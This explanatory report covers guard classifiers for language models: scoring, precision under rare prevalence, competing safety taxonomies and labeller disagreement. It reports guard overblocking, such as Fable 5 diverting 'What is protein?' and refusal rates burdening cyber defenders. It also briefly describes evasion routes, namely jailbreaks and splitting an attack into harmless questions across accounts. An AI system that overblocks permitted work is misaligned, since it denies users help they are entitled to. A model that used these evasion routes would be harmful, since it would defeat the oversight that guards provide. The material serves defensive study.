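# Classifier guardrails for language model outputs: defining unsafe content, finding rare examples and calibrating scores

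## What a guard classifier does and how its errors are counted

A guard model, or guard, is a classifier, separate from the language model it protects, that checks the model's inputs and outputs against a written safety policy. It gives each input or output a score between 0 and 1 for the label "unsafe", and the surrounding system uses that score to decide whether to let the text through. Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants use guards to catch requests for malware or dangerous laboratory methods, sexual content involving minors, encouragement of self-harm, and anything else their policies prohibit.

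Developers also train the language model itself to refuse such requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply in spite of its training. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) give this as the reason for adding a guard in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. A guard can still block the answer after a jailbreak has worked on the model. The guard also makes mistakes, but a harmful request now has to get past both.

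A separate classifier is also easier to change. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a guard that stopped almost all biology questions. Over the following weeks, the company rewrote the guard's rules and retrained it on them. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this reduced how many biology requests the system diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests.

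Anthropic's API for Fable 5 returns the same "refusal" marker whether a classifier stopped the request or the model itself declined, and developers have to check an attached category to see which classifier acted. Anyone who measures a guard by counting refusals first has to separate the classifier's blocks from the model's own refusals.

### One exchange, from prompt to answer

When a user sends a question to Claude Opus 5.5, classifiers check the request before the model answers, a step known as prompt classification. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the check covers memory, files, web search results and content from connected services as well as the user's latest message, so a document the user didn't write can trigger the guard. If the guard flags the request at this point, the user gets no answer from that model. Developers receive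 an empty reply with a policy area attached, such as "cyber" or "bio", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

If the request passes, the model writes its answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the guard classifies that answer too, which is called response classification. An answer can look harmless on its own but harmful when read with its question, so Anthropic's researchers moved to a guard that takes both as input. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that first assesses the prompt, then reassesses the prompt and the growing answer together after each batch of tokens.

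Designers of a guard must choose how often it checks an answer in progress. Waiting for the whole answer gives the guard full context, but the user either waits as well or has already read the text. Checking after every token lets the guard step in at once, but it requires one verdict per token, many of them on fragments too short to mean much. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks at the end of each sentence. It buffers new text and shows the user each sentence only after the guard has passed it, while the model is already writing the next one. Across five benchmarks it caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to forecast how harmful the likely continuation of a partial answer is, so that it can intervene before the violation appears. Presumably such a guard will also stop some answers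 that would have stayed harmless.

The response to a flag depends on the policy area. On Opus 5.5, Anthropic sends flagged biology requests to the less capable Opus 5, but blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. A flag can also arrive halfway through an answer, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text. Some systems defer uncertain cases to a stronger model or a person. Many run a classifier that needs little compute on everything, and one that needs more only on what the first flags. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a guard against leaks of confidential data through coding agents, has three verdicts: allow, block and review. If the verdict is unreadable or doesn't arrive within ten seconds, the system blocks the prompt, on the reasoning that nobody can take back leaked data, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer.

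Guard classifiers now judge more than conversation, partly because of coding agents. An agent acts through tool calls, which are commands to other software, such as to run a program or open a file. *Exstill* (2026), a chip design paper that surveys how the large developers screen traffic, reports that OpenAI's checks against biological misuse on GPT-5's thinking models cover user messages, tool calls and final output. Images are the other large addition, and a guard built for text may be unable to process them.

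### From a score to a count of errors

Most recent guards are language models trained further for this task. Liu and colleagues describe how such a guard produces a score. Its next token should be a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the model assigns a raw number to each label. A standard formula converts these numbers into shares that add up to 1, and the share for "unsafe" is the score. If the raw number for "unsafe" is higher by 2, the score is e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. The system acts when the score is above a threshold, so it would act on this item at a threshold of 0.5 but let it through at 0.9.

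Once a threshold is set, a guard either flags an output or passes it, so its errors can be counted. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe under the policy, and the guard flags 25 outputs, 15 of which are unsafe. The other 10 flags are false positives, and the 5 unsafe outputs that the guard passed are false negatives.

| Measure | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all outputs that are unsafe | 20 / 1,000 = 2% |
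| Precision | Share of flagged outputs that are unsafe | 15 / 25 = 60% |
| Recall | Share of unsafe outputs that the guard flags | 15 / 20 = 75% |
| False positive rate | Share of safe outputs that the guard flags | 10 / 980 = 1.0% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67 |

A lower threshold catches more of the 20 and usually adds false alarms, so every figure in the table except the prevalence applies to only one threshold. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. A perfect guard has an AUPRC of 1, while a guard that assigns scores at random has an AUPRC of roughly the prevalence, 0.02 here. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an AUPRC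 on hateful content of 0.80 for OpenAI's moderation classifier and 0.69 for Perspective API, an older filter for online comments. However, the test set followed OpenAI's own category definitions, and Perspective scored higher, 0.75 to 0.61, on comments labelled for threats under another scheme. AUPRC is useful for comparing classifiers, but an operator still has to choose one threshold, and the guard's errors in use depend on that choice.

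Recall can be badly misleading without the false positive rate. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) ran two text-only guards on requests in image form, but the test software dropped the image before calling the guard. Each guard returned the same verdict on all 300 inputs, which ranged from plainly harmful to plainly innocuous. Anyone who looked only at the harmful inputs would have concluded that the guards were poor at judging images, though they had received none. The paper proposes subtracting the share of harmless inputs blocked from the share of harmful inputs blocked. For these guards, the difference was exactly zero on images, compared with 87 and 80 percentage points on ordinary text.

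Error rates also depend on what counts as one item. If a guard checks a ten-sentence answer after every sentence, a single false alarm is enough to stop the answer. With a 1% false positive rate per check and independent errors, the guard would stop about 9.6% of safe ten-sentence answers. Errors on successive pieces of the same answer are surely not independent, so the true figure would be lower, though still above 1%. Yu and colleagues therefore count a safe answer as a false positive if the guard flags it at any point. By this count, the false positive rates of the existing guards they tested ranged from 3.8% (a version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard made for streaming, on XSTest, a benchmark for needless refusals) to 59.4% (Meta's Llama Guard 3, on the benchmark that Yu and colleagues built).

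Counting by session raises the same problem. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger a switch to a weaker model. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* contrasted this figure with users' complaints of frequent false alarms. If a session held 20 requests and flags fell independently, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. A per-session rate should therefore not be compared with a per-request rate, even when both are correct.

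### Why rare content changes the arithmetic

Most traffic is harmless. Markov and colleagues labelled random samples of OpenAI's production traffic and found that 3.4% had at least one undesired label. Narrower categories were far rarer, with 0.09% labelled as self-harm and 0.03% as hateful content that threatens or calls for violence.

A guard with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate can still have low precision when unsafe outputs are rare. If 0.1% of 1,000,000 outputs are unsafe, the guard flags 950 of the 1,000 unsafe outputs and 9,990 of the 999,000 safe ones. Only 950 of its 10,940 flags are correct, so its precision is 8.7%. A reviewer would find about eleven in every twelve flags mistaken.

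Better recall barely helps. A guard that caught all 1,000 unsafe outputs at the same false positive rate would have a precision of 9.1%. What helps is a lower false positive rate: at 0.05% the guard flags about 500 safe outputs alongside the 950 unsafe ones, and precision rises to about 66%. The general formula, with π for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

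Precision exceeds one half only when f(1 − π) is smaller than rπ, where f is the false positive rate, π is the prevalence of unsafe content and r is recall. When unsafe content is rare, the false positive rate therefore has to be about as low as the prevalence, or lower.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading here. The guard with the 1% false positive rate is right on 99.0% of the million outputs, but a guard that never flags anything is right on 99.9%. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their human labellers, because labellers and auditors could agree at an arbitrarily high rate simply because safe items were so common. They instead calculated F1 for each category, on samples chosen to include enough suspected violations.

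The problem is hard to see in benchmarks because they usually contain a far higher proportion of unsafe examples than traffic does. The comparison below shows the same guard's results on a test set that is half safe and half unsafe, and on the million outputs.

| Setting | Prevalence | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced benchmark | 50% | 95% | 1% | 99.0% | 0.97 |
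| Traffic | 0.1% | 95% | 1% | 8.7% | 0.16 |
| Traffic, stricter guard | 0.1% | 95% | 0.05% | 66% | 0.78 |

The guard is the same in the first and second rows. Precision, F1 and AUPRC depend on the mix of items. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the mix in the same way, but benchmark values can be used to recalculate precision and F1 for real traffic only if the benchmark's safe and unsafe items each resemble those in the traffic. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, a guard that can process images separated harmful from harmless inputs by 85 to 88 points when the harmless ones were ordinary, but by only 18 to 23 points when they were chosen to be hard. Training data also needs to resemble the traffic. A classifier that Markov and colleagues trained only on public data had an AUPRC of 0.063 for self-harm on OpenAI's production traffic. With synthetic examples and labelled samples of that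 traffic added to the training set, the AUPRC was 0.621.

A false positive rate of 0.05% seems to be within reach for a narrow policy. On a month of Claude traffic, Cunningham and colleagues' guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with 0.38% reported for the first version of the system. The 0.05% includes both correct and mistaken flags, so the false positive rate can hardly be higher than that. The precision, or share of flags that were correct, is unknown and could be anywhere from nearly none to nearly all.

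An average false positive rate also doesn't show which users the errors affect. A rate that most users never notice can make a model nearly useless for a biologist. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that one day after Fable 5 launched, asking "What is protein?" switched a journalist to a weaker model. In *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the guard's refusals were counted as wrong answers.

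These calculations assume that somebody knows which outputs are unsafe, which isn't simple to determine. Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the guard's scope, but also applies the term to very low-risk requests that it had deliberately placed inside a safety margin. Whether flagging "What is protein?" was an error depends on which usage is meant, so the first open question is what the label means. The second is where to get labelled examples, since a random sample of 10,000 outputs from the traffic above would contain only about ten unsafe ones. The third is what the score means. Liu and colleagues found that guards tend to be overconfident, with scores that overstate their accuracy, so an operator can't assume that 0.9 means a 90% chance of a violation.

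## What "unsafe" means in a safety policy

A guard's label is right or wrong only relative to a policy. Markov and colleagues write of "undesired" rather than "unsafe" content, and suggest defining misuse as any use of a model that the moderating body doesn't want to allow. Under that definition, two companies can give the same text opposite labels and both be correct.

### Four meanings of the word

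People call content unsafe because it breaks a written policy, is illegal, would do harm if used, or offends. A message threatening to kill a neighbour probably meets all four criteria, but many cases do not. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 categories of violation on Roblox, a gaming platform with many young users. One is soliciting tips, which is generally legal and offends almost nobody. The table compares this case with four others.

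| Content | Breaks a policy? | Illegal? | Harmful if used? | Offensive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A player asks other players for a tip | Yes, on Roblox | Generally not | Hardly | No |
| A news report quotes a racist slogan to criticize it | Not under OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy | Generally not | Hardly | To many readers |
| An erotic story about adults | Yes, under the same taxonomy | Not in most countries | Hardly | To some readers |
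| Working code that exploits a flaw in a server | Depends on the customer | Depends on who runs it, and against whose server | Yes | No |
| The full lyrics of a recent song | Yes, where the policy covers intellectual property | Often | Only to the songwriter's income | No |

Labellers apply the written policy and the guard learns from their labels, so its score estimates whether an output breaks that policy. Illegality, harm and offence affect the score only if the policy covers them. An operator therefore can't infer from a recall of 95% how much harm the guard prevented, because the 5% it missed could be swearing or weapon designs.

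*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard that answers one yes-or-no question about a text at a time, so each answer explicitly depends on a rule. One example in its test set pairs a text about a kidnapping with the question of whether the text describes deliberate physical harm. The correct answer is "no", although almost anyone would call the text unsafe.

One advantage of basing definitions on law is that legislators have already argued over the wording. OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy uses law to define one level of sexual content as depictions of acts that could be illegal if they happened in real life today. Markov and colleagues note that this followed United States law most closely. A company in another country would have to redraw the category, and a change in the law could move its boundary without anyone editing the policy. The definition also concerns the depicted act, so a story that is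 legal to publish can still fall under the rule. For other content, legality depends on facts that the text may not contain, such as whether a server's owner agreed to an attack on it.

### OpenAI's taxonomy of 2022

OpenAI's taxonomy has five topics and divides three of them by severity. Markov and colleagues distinguished severity levels because a call to kill all members of a group can have different repercussions from a claim that they are dishonest.

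| Topic | Undesired | Not undesired |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | S3: involves minors. S2: depicts acts that could be illegal in real life. S1: other erotic content | S0: non-erotic or in context, such as sex education |
| Hateful content | H2: threatens or calls for violence. H1: derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements | H0.a: neutral mention of a group. H0.b: hate speech in context, such as a quotation for comment |
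| Violence | V2: extremely graphic. V1: threatens or supports violence | V0: neutral depiction in context |
| Self-harm | Graphic description or support | No separate level |
| Harassment | Could serve to torment or annoy real people, or makes harassment more likely | No separate level |

The same slogan calling for violence is H2 when a supporter posts it and H0.b when a journalist quotes it to criticize the supporter. Markov and colleagues label the training example "Threatening to kill all immigrants will get you thrown in jail" as "not hateful". A guard that learned to flag the phrase "kill all immigrants" would misclassify it.

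The classifier gives eight scores, one for each topic and one each for S3, H2 and V2, so it doesn't score every category in the table separately. For example, the closest it comes to reporting H1 is a flag for hate without a flag for H2. The scores also don't measure severity. A hate score of 0.6 means that the classifier weakly predicts "hateful", and the text could still be a call for murder in unusual wording.

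Except for harassment, the topics concern what a text depicts or expresses much more than what a reader could do with it. Exploit code, instructions for fraud and a recipe for a nerve agent have no separate category, though all three would cause more harm if used than an erotic story. This gap probably mattered less in 2022, when language models were worse at helping with such things.

### Lists that don't line up

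MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has a list of 12 hazards called AILuminate. The categories of Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 follow the MLCommons scheme. Most of the hazards involve crimes or harm to someone's interests. The next table compares the list with OpenAI's and Roblox's. The matches are based on names and short descriptions, so some are looser than they look.

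| MLCommons hazard | Nearest in OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy | Nearest on Roblox |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | Violence, in part | Terrorism and violent extremism; threats |
| Weapons | None | Illegal and regulated goods, in part |
| Nonviolent crime | None | Illegal and regulated goods; cheating and scams |
| Sexual crimes | S2, in part | Romantic and sexual content, in part |
| Child sexual abuse | S3 | Child exploitation |
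| Sexually explicit content | S1 | Romantic and sexual content |
| Hate | Hateful content | Discrimination, slurs and hate speech |
| Suicide and self-harm | Self-harm | Suicide and self-injury |
| Defamation | None | None |
| Privacy | None | Sharing personal information |
| Intellectual property | None | Intellectual property violations |
| Specialized advice (medical, legal, financial) | None | None |
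| None | Harassment | Threats, bullying and harassment |
| None | None | Profanity; political figures; tipping; paid random items; directing users off-platform |

Missing categories are easier to fix than overlapping ones, because a developer can see what is missing and add it. Roblox puts romance and sex into one category, so a flag from a Roblox guard doesn't show whether the text was sexually explicit or one child asking another on a date. A guard with the MLCommons categories would allow the invitation, which Roblox may want to stop. Renaming labels can't convert either guard's verdicts into the other's, so somebody has to read the texts again.

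Roblox's test set contains 892 violating examples, of which 198 (22%) fall under profanity, political figures or directing users off-platform. A guard that applied the 12 MLCommons hazards perfectly would not flag most of those 198.

Even people who adopt the standard may change it. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) merged the 12 hazards into seven categories when they trained small guards to imitate Llama Guard 3 (*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*). They did this partly because some hazards share features and partly because others, including weapons and child sexual abuse, had too little public training data. Hate and defamation became one category, so a flag no longer shows which of the two occurred. They also widened the privacy category to include leaks of confidential company information. They say no public standard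 covers such leaks, and they found no public collection of them to train on.

The codes themselves invite mistakes. "S2" stands for nonviolent crime in the MLCommons list and for depictions of illegal sexual acts in OpenAI's.

### What happened when two classifiers met each other's labels

Markov and colleagues ran their classifier and Perspective API on the same texts and compared AUPRC. Perspective comes from Jigsaw, a Google unit, and its main score is for "toxicity", meaning comments rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. This is close to "unsafe" in the sense of offensive. OpenAI's taxonomy has no such category, so they used its harassment score in place of toxicity and its violence score in place of threats.

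| Test set | Category | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's labels | Hate | 0.797 | 0.691 |
| OpenAI's labels | Violence | 0.737 | 0.520 |
| Jigsaw's labels | Toxicity | 0.930 (approximate match) | 0.977 |
| Jigsaw's labels | Threats | 0.614 (approximate match) | 0.749 |
| Jigsaw's labels | Insults | 0.855 | 0.881 |
| Jigsaw's labels | Hate against identity groups | 0.689 | 0.664 |
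| TweetEval (Twitter posts) | Hate | 0.647 | 0.596 |
| Stormfront (a white supremacist forum) | Hate | 0.905 | 0.875 |

Only figures within a row are comparable, since the test sets differ in their mix of texts. Each classifier mostly did best on labels from its own taxonomy, which Markov and colleagues take as evidence that a classifier needs the same definitions in training and in use. The toxicity result fits this well, since OpenAI had trained its classifier on part of Jigsaw's data and it still lost on four of Jigsaw's five categories.

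Differences in definitions explain the hate results less well. OpenAI's classifier scored higher on hate in all four test sets, including Jigsaw's own and two that neither company labelled, so its lead on its own labels may come as much from being a better classifier as from familiar definitions. On toxicity and threats, a low score could come from either mismatched categories or a poor classifier. The cause hardly matters to somebody choosing a guard, because a guard with no category for the content they want to catch will do badly at catching it.

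### The argument for one universal classifier

A developer who offers one guard with fixed categories to every customer relies on an argument of roughly this form:

1. There is a common core of content that is unsafe wherever it appears.
2. People can write that core down as rules.
3. Labellers apply the rules alike.
4. The text alone settles the verdict.

If all four hold, one classifier trained once on labelled text can serve everybody. Without a common core, there is no single definition of "unsafe" for it to learn. Unless labellers apply the rules in the same way, the training labels contradict each other, and Markov and colleagues concede that some labelling decisions are subjective. And if whether a text is unsafe depends on something outside the text, a classifier that reads only the text must be wrong for some customers, however good its training data.

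#### Is there a common core?

The Roblox, OpenAI and MLCommons taxonomies above all include sexual abuse of children, hate and encouragement of self-harm. This shared core is much smaller than any of the policies, and even within it the three organizations agree more clearly on the topics than on where to draw their boundaries.

Some text is acceptable for one deployer and unacceptable for another. Nandwana and colleagues give the example of dating, which may be fine in a product for adults but inappropriate in one for users under 18. *Shieldstral* contrasts a cybersecurity research tool with a mental health support platform, where the same content could be deeply harmful. Its developers also found that publicly available safety datasets differ in how strict they need to be. They paired jailbreak data with instructions to flag even subtle attacks, and answer-quality data with instructions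 to flag only clear harm. A guard trained on both sets of labels without such instructions would learn a mixture of the two standards that neither set of labellers intended.

So a universal classifier for the core seems possible, but most deployers would need a second guard for the rest of their policy.

#### Can people write it down as rules?

OpenAI's taxonomy counts the sentence "I will kill you" as violence, though Markov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be undesired in fiction. An exception for novels is easy to write, and V0 already exempts neutral depictions in context. But an exception for everything labelled fiction would also let through a story in which one character reads another a working recipe for explosives. The rule has to exempt the threat, which harms nobody in a novel, without exempting the recipe, which works as well there as anywhere else. Policy writers can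 do this by deciding for each category whether they are worried about expression or about use, a distinction that a single "violence" heading blurs.

A policy can also mislabel refusals. Suppose a user asks how to build a weapon at home and the model replies that it won't explain how to build a weapon at home. A rule against "content about building weapons" would catch the reply because it repeats the dangerous words. *Shieldstral* includes a similar training example, in which the guard receives a request and a refusal and must classify whether the response promotes physical violence. The right label is "no", but it could be "yes" if the question were whether the user asked for something the policy forbids. A rule therefore has to specify whether it applies to the request, the response, or the whole exchange, or else it will penalize the model for refusing.

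Neighbouring categories also need a boundary between them. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues separate harmful advice from instructions to commit a crime, but it's not obvious which category a guide to hiding income from the tax office belongs in. Their guard can flag both categories at once, which avoids the problem as long as the system treats both the same way.

These problems can all be fixed, but the fixes make the rules longer. I think the premise still holds for any single policy whose owner keeps revising it, but each fix makes the rules more specific to that owner.

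#### Does the text alone settle the verdict?

Sometimes a guard lacks context because it didn't receive the relevant text. If it receives only the line "I will kill you", it can't detect that the line comes from chapter 12 of a novel. A developer can fix this by sending it the chapter. The problem is harder when harmless answers add up to a harmful one. A user might ask which software a company's website runs on, then how a certain flaw in that software works, then how to send a server a malformed request. Each answer would suit a textbook, but together they give the user most of an attack. A guard that classifies one exchange at a time passes all three, which is correct under its rules.

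Judging the whole conversation helps. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model responds more safely than its predecessor in severe cases where the risk emerges from the broader context rather than an explicit request, though it gives no figure. But a user can spread the questions over several accounts or several companies' models, so that no guard receives the full text.

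Other context isn't in the text at all. Two people can send identical requests for code that exploits a flaw in a server, when one has a contract to test that server and the other wants to rob its owner. Reading the requests more carefully doesn't show which is which, and neither does adding "I am authorized to do this", since the thief can type it too.

In 2026 OpenAI began to decide such cases by who the customer was. Many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI says in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that the safeguards screening cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, can also block legitimate defensive work. Approved customers in a tier called Daybreak Blue get the same model without those safeguards. OpenAI controls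 access through identity checks, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations. The guard can therefore block a request from an ordinary customer while the same text from an approved defender reaches the model.

Removing the guard had little effect on the requests OpenAI chose to measure. In its internal test of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing authentication, Sol completed 1.5% with the safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. The model itself refused nearly all the rest. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with further training that OpenAI offers in a more restricted tier called Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. That increase is mostly due to the different model, so it is weak evidence about the effect of guards. The test also leaves out ordinary defensive work such as code review and malware analysis, where the guard would probably make more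 difference.

OpenAI set up Astra to respond differently to different users. According to the safety overview, its training lets the company make it refuse more often, and on a wider range of dual-use topics, for users flagged as potentially high risk. Users under 18 have separate limits. At release, Astra would help with secure code review but not with creating exploits. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that trusted Daybreak users would eventually get access to more of its capabilities. Fortune (2026) described a plan to widen access through Daybreak Blue after OpenAI had seen how the model performed with a small first group.

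In November OpenAI added *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model that finds exploitable flaws and is trained to stay within the scope researchers set. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, calls it an Astra model. Like GPT-5.6-Cyber, it had special training, so it is weaker evidence about guards than Daybreak Blue is. Customers for OpenAI's cyber models include NATO's communications agency and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. OpenAI can check these institutions' identities, which no classifier can do from a prompt.

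A universal classifier can still work if it reports only what a text contains, such as "exploit development, 0.97", and doesn't decide whether the text is unsafe. Each deployer then decides what to do about that content for each customer. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues built their guard this way, with a separate score and an adjustable threshold for each category. This approach works for exploit code, where customers differ over whether to allow a category. It doesn't work for dating on Roblox, because a deployer can't turn on a category that the classifier never learned, and a threshold can't separate romance from sex if one score covers both.

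### Standard categories or the deployer's own policy

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues argue for a public standard, saying that verdicts under a private taxonomy can't be compared across systems or cited. Without one, they couldn't compare their own models with three other open guards, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and WildGuard, because the hazard categories differed too much. Shared categories could also let companies pool their examples of rare violations and let an outsider check one company's claims against another's.

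Nandwana and colleagues argue that each deployer should write its own policy, because a guard built for a general audience may be too restrictive for adults in private and dangerously permissive on a platform for children. They work for Roblox, which needs such policies, but their argument applies to any company with users of different ages. They assembled training data from several public sources and kept each source's labels and definitions instead of forcing them into one scheme. In principle, a guard that takes the policy as an input can then apply definitions that were not in its training data.

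A deployer's own policy is harder for anyone else to check, and a company could write a lax one and report high recall against it. The company also has to find examples of its rare categories itself. Roblox's test set has 2,872 examples, each with a label that at least two of three policy experts agreed on. Only five concern soliciting donations and only two concern paid random items, so measured recall on paid random items can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

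It probably makes sense for most deployers to use the standard categories where they fit and write extra ones where they don't, as da Cruz Filho and colleagues did for company secrets. Deployers will have to find and label their own examples for the extra categories, because nobody else is collecting them.

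## When labellers disagree: what counts as the correct label

After writing a policy, a deployer needs people to label examples by it, and they often label the same text differently. Deployers usually treat the majority's label as correct and train the guard on it. Whether this is sensible depends on why the labellers disagreed.

### Four causes of disagreement

Suppose two labellers read a chatbot's plan for a five-day fast, and only one labels it as encouraging self-harm. They may disagree because one clicked the wrong button, because the policy bans "encouraging self-harm" without saying whether extreme diets count, or because one knows too little medicine to judge the danger. Or they might agree about the danger but disagree about whether a chatbot should help adults take such risks.

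| Cause | Do better instructions remove it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | Hardly | A second labeller, audits |
| A vague rule | Mostly | Regular discussion of edge cases |
| Lack of expertise | In part | Labellers who know the field |
| A difference in values | They can settle the label but not the disagreement | A record of who disagreed |

Adding a sentence about fasting plans to the policy would settle disagreements caused by the vague rule. Markov and colleagues found that imprecise instructions forced OpenAI's labellers to rely on their own judgement, and the resulting inconsistent labels made the classifier harder to train. Instructions help less when labellers lack expertise, because a glossary can explain only the terms its writer thought of.

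Instructing labellers to apply the policy owner's view instead of their own can also get people with different values to give the same label. This is legitimate when the label means "breaks this policy". But a rule against "derogatory" content still leaves each labeller to decide what is derogatory, and the people whose views were overruled may be the guard's future users.

The votes alone don't show why the labellers disagreed. Asking the same people to label the items again a week later would reveal many slips, and asking them to quote the rule they applied would reveal many vague rules.

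### How OpenAI checked its labels in 2022

OpenAI's quality control began with regular meetings in which staff reviewed ambiguous cases and items on which the outside labellers and OpenAI's own auditors disagreed. Staff then added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions. Markov and colleagues call these meetings "calibration sessions", but they are unrelated to calibrating scores.

Auditors also checked finished labels. Most items are safe, which inflates the raw agreement rate, so for each category the auditors reviewed 10 random items that labellers had marked as undesired and 10 that the current classifier scored above 50%. They used the first group to find safe items that labellers had wrongly flagged, and the second to find violations that labellers had missed.

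Suppose the auditors confirm 8 of the 10 items marked as undesired. They also find 8 violations among the 10 high-scoring items, of which the labellers had caught 6, with no false alarms. In total, the labellers marked 14 violations correctly, raised 2 false alarms and missed 2 violations, for an F1 of 0.875. OpenAI used a low F1 in a category to identify which part of the instructions to teach again. The figure is rough with only 20 items, and it leaves out violations that both the labellers and the classifier missed. It also assumes that the auditors are always right.

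To find mistakes in the training data, OpenAI periodically split it into two halves and trained a separate model on each. Each model then scored the half it had not trained on, and the system flagged every item where the prediction contradicted the label. Auditors checked a random sample of the flagged items. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, labellers reviewed all the flagged items again. The rule did not require this second review when the share was lower, even if about a quarter of the flagged labels were probably wrong.

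This cross-check is good at finding random labelling mistakes, since two models are unlikely to learn the same one. It can't detect when all the labellers misread a rule in the same way, because both halves contain the misreading and both models learn it.

Random labelling errors also seem to do less damage in training. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a small guard lost only 0.81 F1 points (out of 100) for each 10% of training labels corrupted at random. Labellers' real mistakes tend to cluster on particular kinds of text, so this result doesn't justify a vague policy.

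### Who disagrees about chatbot safety

Most labelling projects collect three to five ratings per conversation, which is too few to study disagreement closely. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States, balancing age and ethnicity as far as they could, and had each person rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a "yes" to any of them counted as a verdict of "unsafe".

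After removing 19 raters for poor work, Aroyo and colleagues had 104 verdicts on each conversation. About 33% of all verdicts were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and 6% were "unsure". Google's in-house safety experts had also labelled each conversation, and the crowd's majority verdict differed from the expert label on 34% of them. The expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's was "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse was true on only 4%.

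Careless mistakes are unlikely to explain such a one-sided gap between the experts and the majority vote of about a hundred people. The experts, who also write guidelines for raters, either applied a stricter standard or recognized harms that the crowd missed. A guard trained on the crowd's majority labels would therefore learn to pass nearly a third of these conversations even though the experts judged them unsafe.

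Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from error. Their own filter removed people who worked suspiciously fast and people who gave every conversation the same label, but some of the second group may have sincerely thought that nothing in the set was unsafe.

#### Groups or individuals?

Aroyo and colleagues recorded raters' backgrounds because they expected people with different social experiences to judge safety differently. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that agreement on the DICES conversations was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and that demographics only weakly predicted the ratings. On a separate set of toxic comments, agreement was almost as low (0.27), but demographics, especially age, predicted the ratings well. Low agreement alone is therefore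 not evidence that demographic groups disagree with each other.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Jiang and colleagues and by Orlikowski and colleagues, in which individual raters' behaviour predicted labels better than broad demographics did. It also cites a 2024 study that found the same for moral values. But asking people about their values costs more than asking their age, and the paper's own analysis finds that culture matters even in safety datasets not designed to bring out cultural differences.

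*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) infers from people's labels which rules they seem to follow. Rules distinctive to one demographic group applied mostly to texts that the group labelled differently from other groups. The paper doesn't claim that identity causes the difference.

The evidence suggests that disagreement between labellers depends more on individual differences than on demographic group, though group still matters. A demographically balanced panel may therefore still hold a narrow range of values.

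### Harm that only a specialist recognizes

In finance, a "haircut" is a deduction from an asset's value to allow for risk. A request for ways to hide large haircuts is therefore a request for help misleading investors, but a labeller who doesn't know the term could easily label it safe. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a guard for such cases in finance, medicine and law. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had a language model write harmful and harmless prompts based on them. Three other models then labelled the results.

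The paper's test set has 2,275 items. Several of the paper's authors who had worked in banking checked the models' finance labels and agreed with them almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for answers. However, they started from the models' labels, which may have influenced them, and no specialists checked the medical or legal labels.

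| Guard | Finance prompts | Medical prompts | Legal prompts | All prompts | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| WildGuard, a general guard | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 77.4 |
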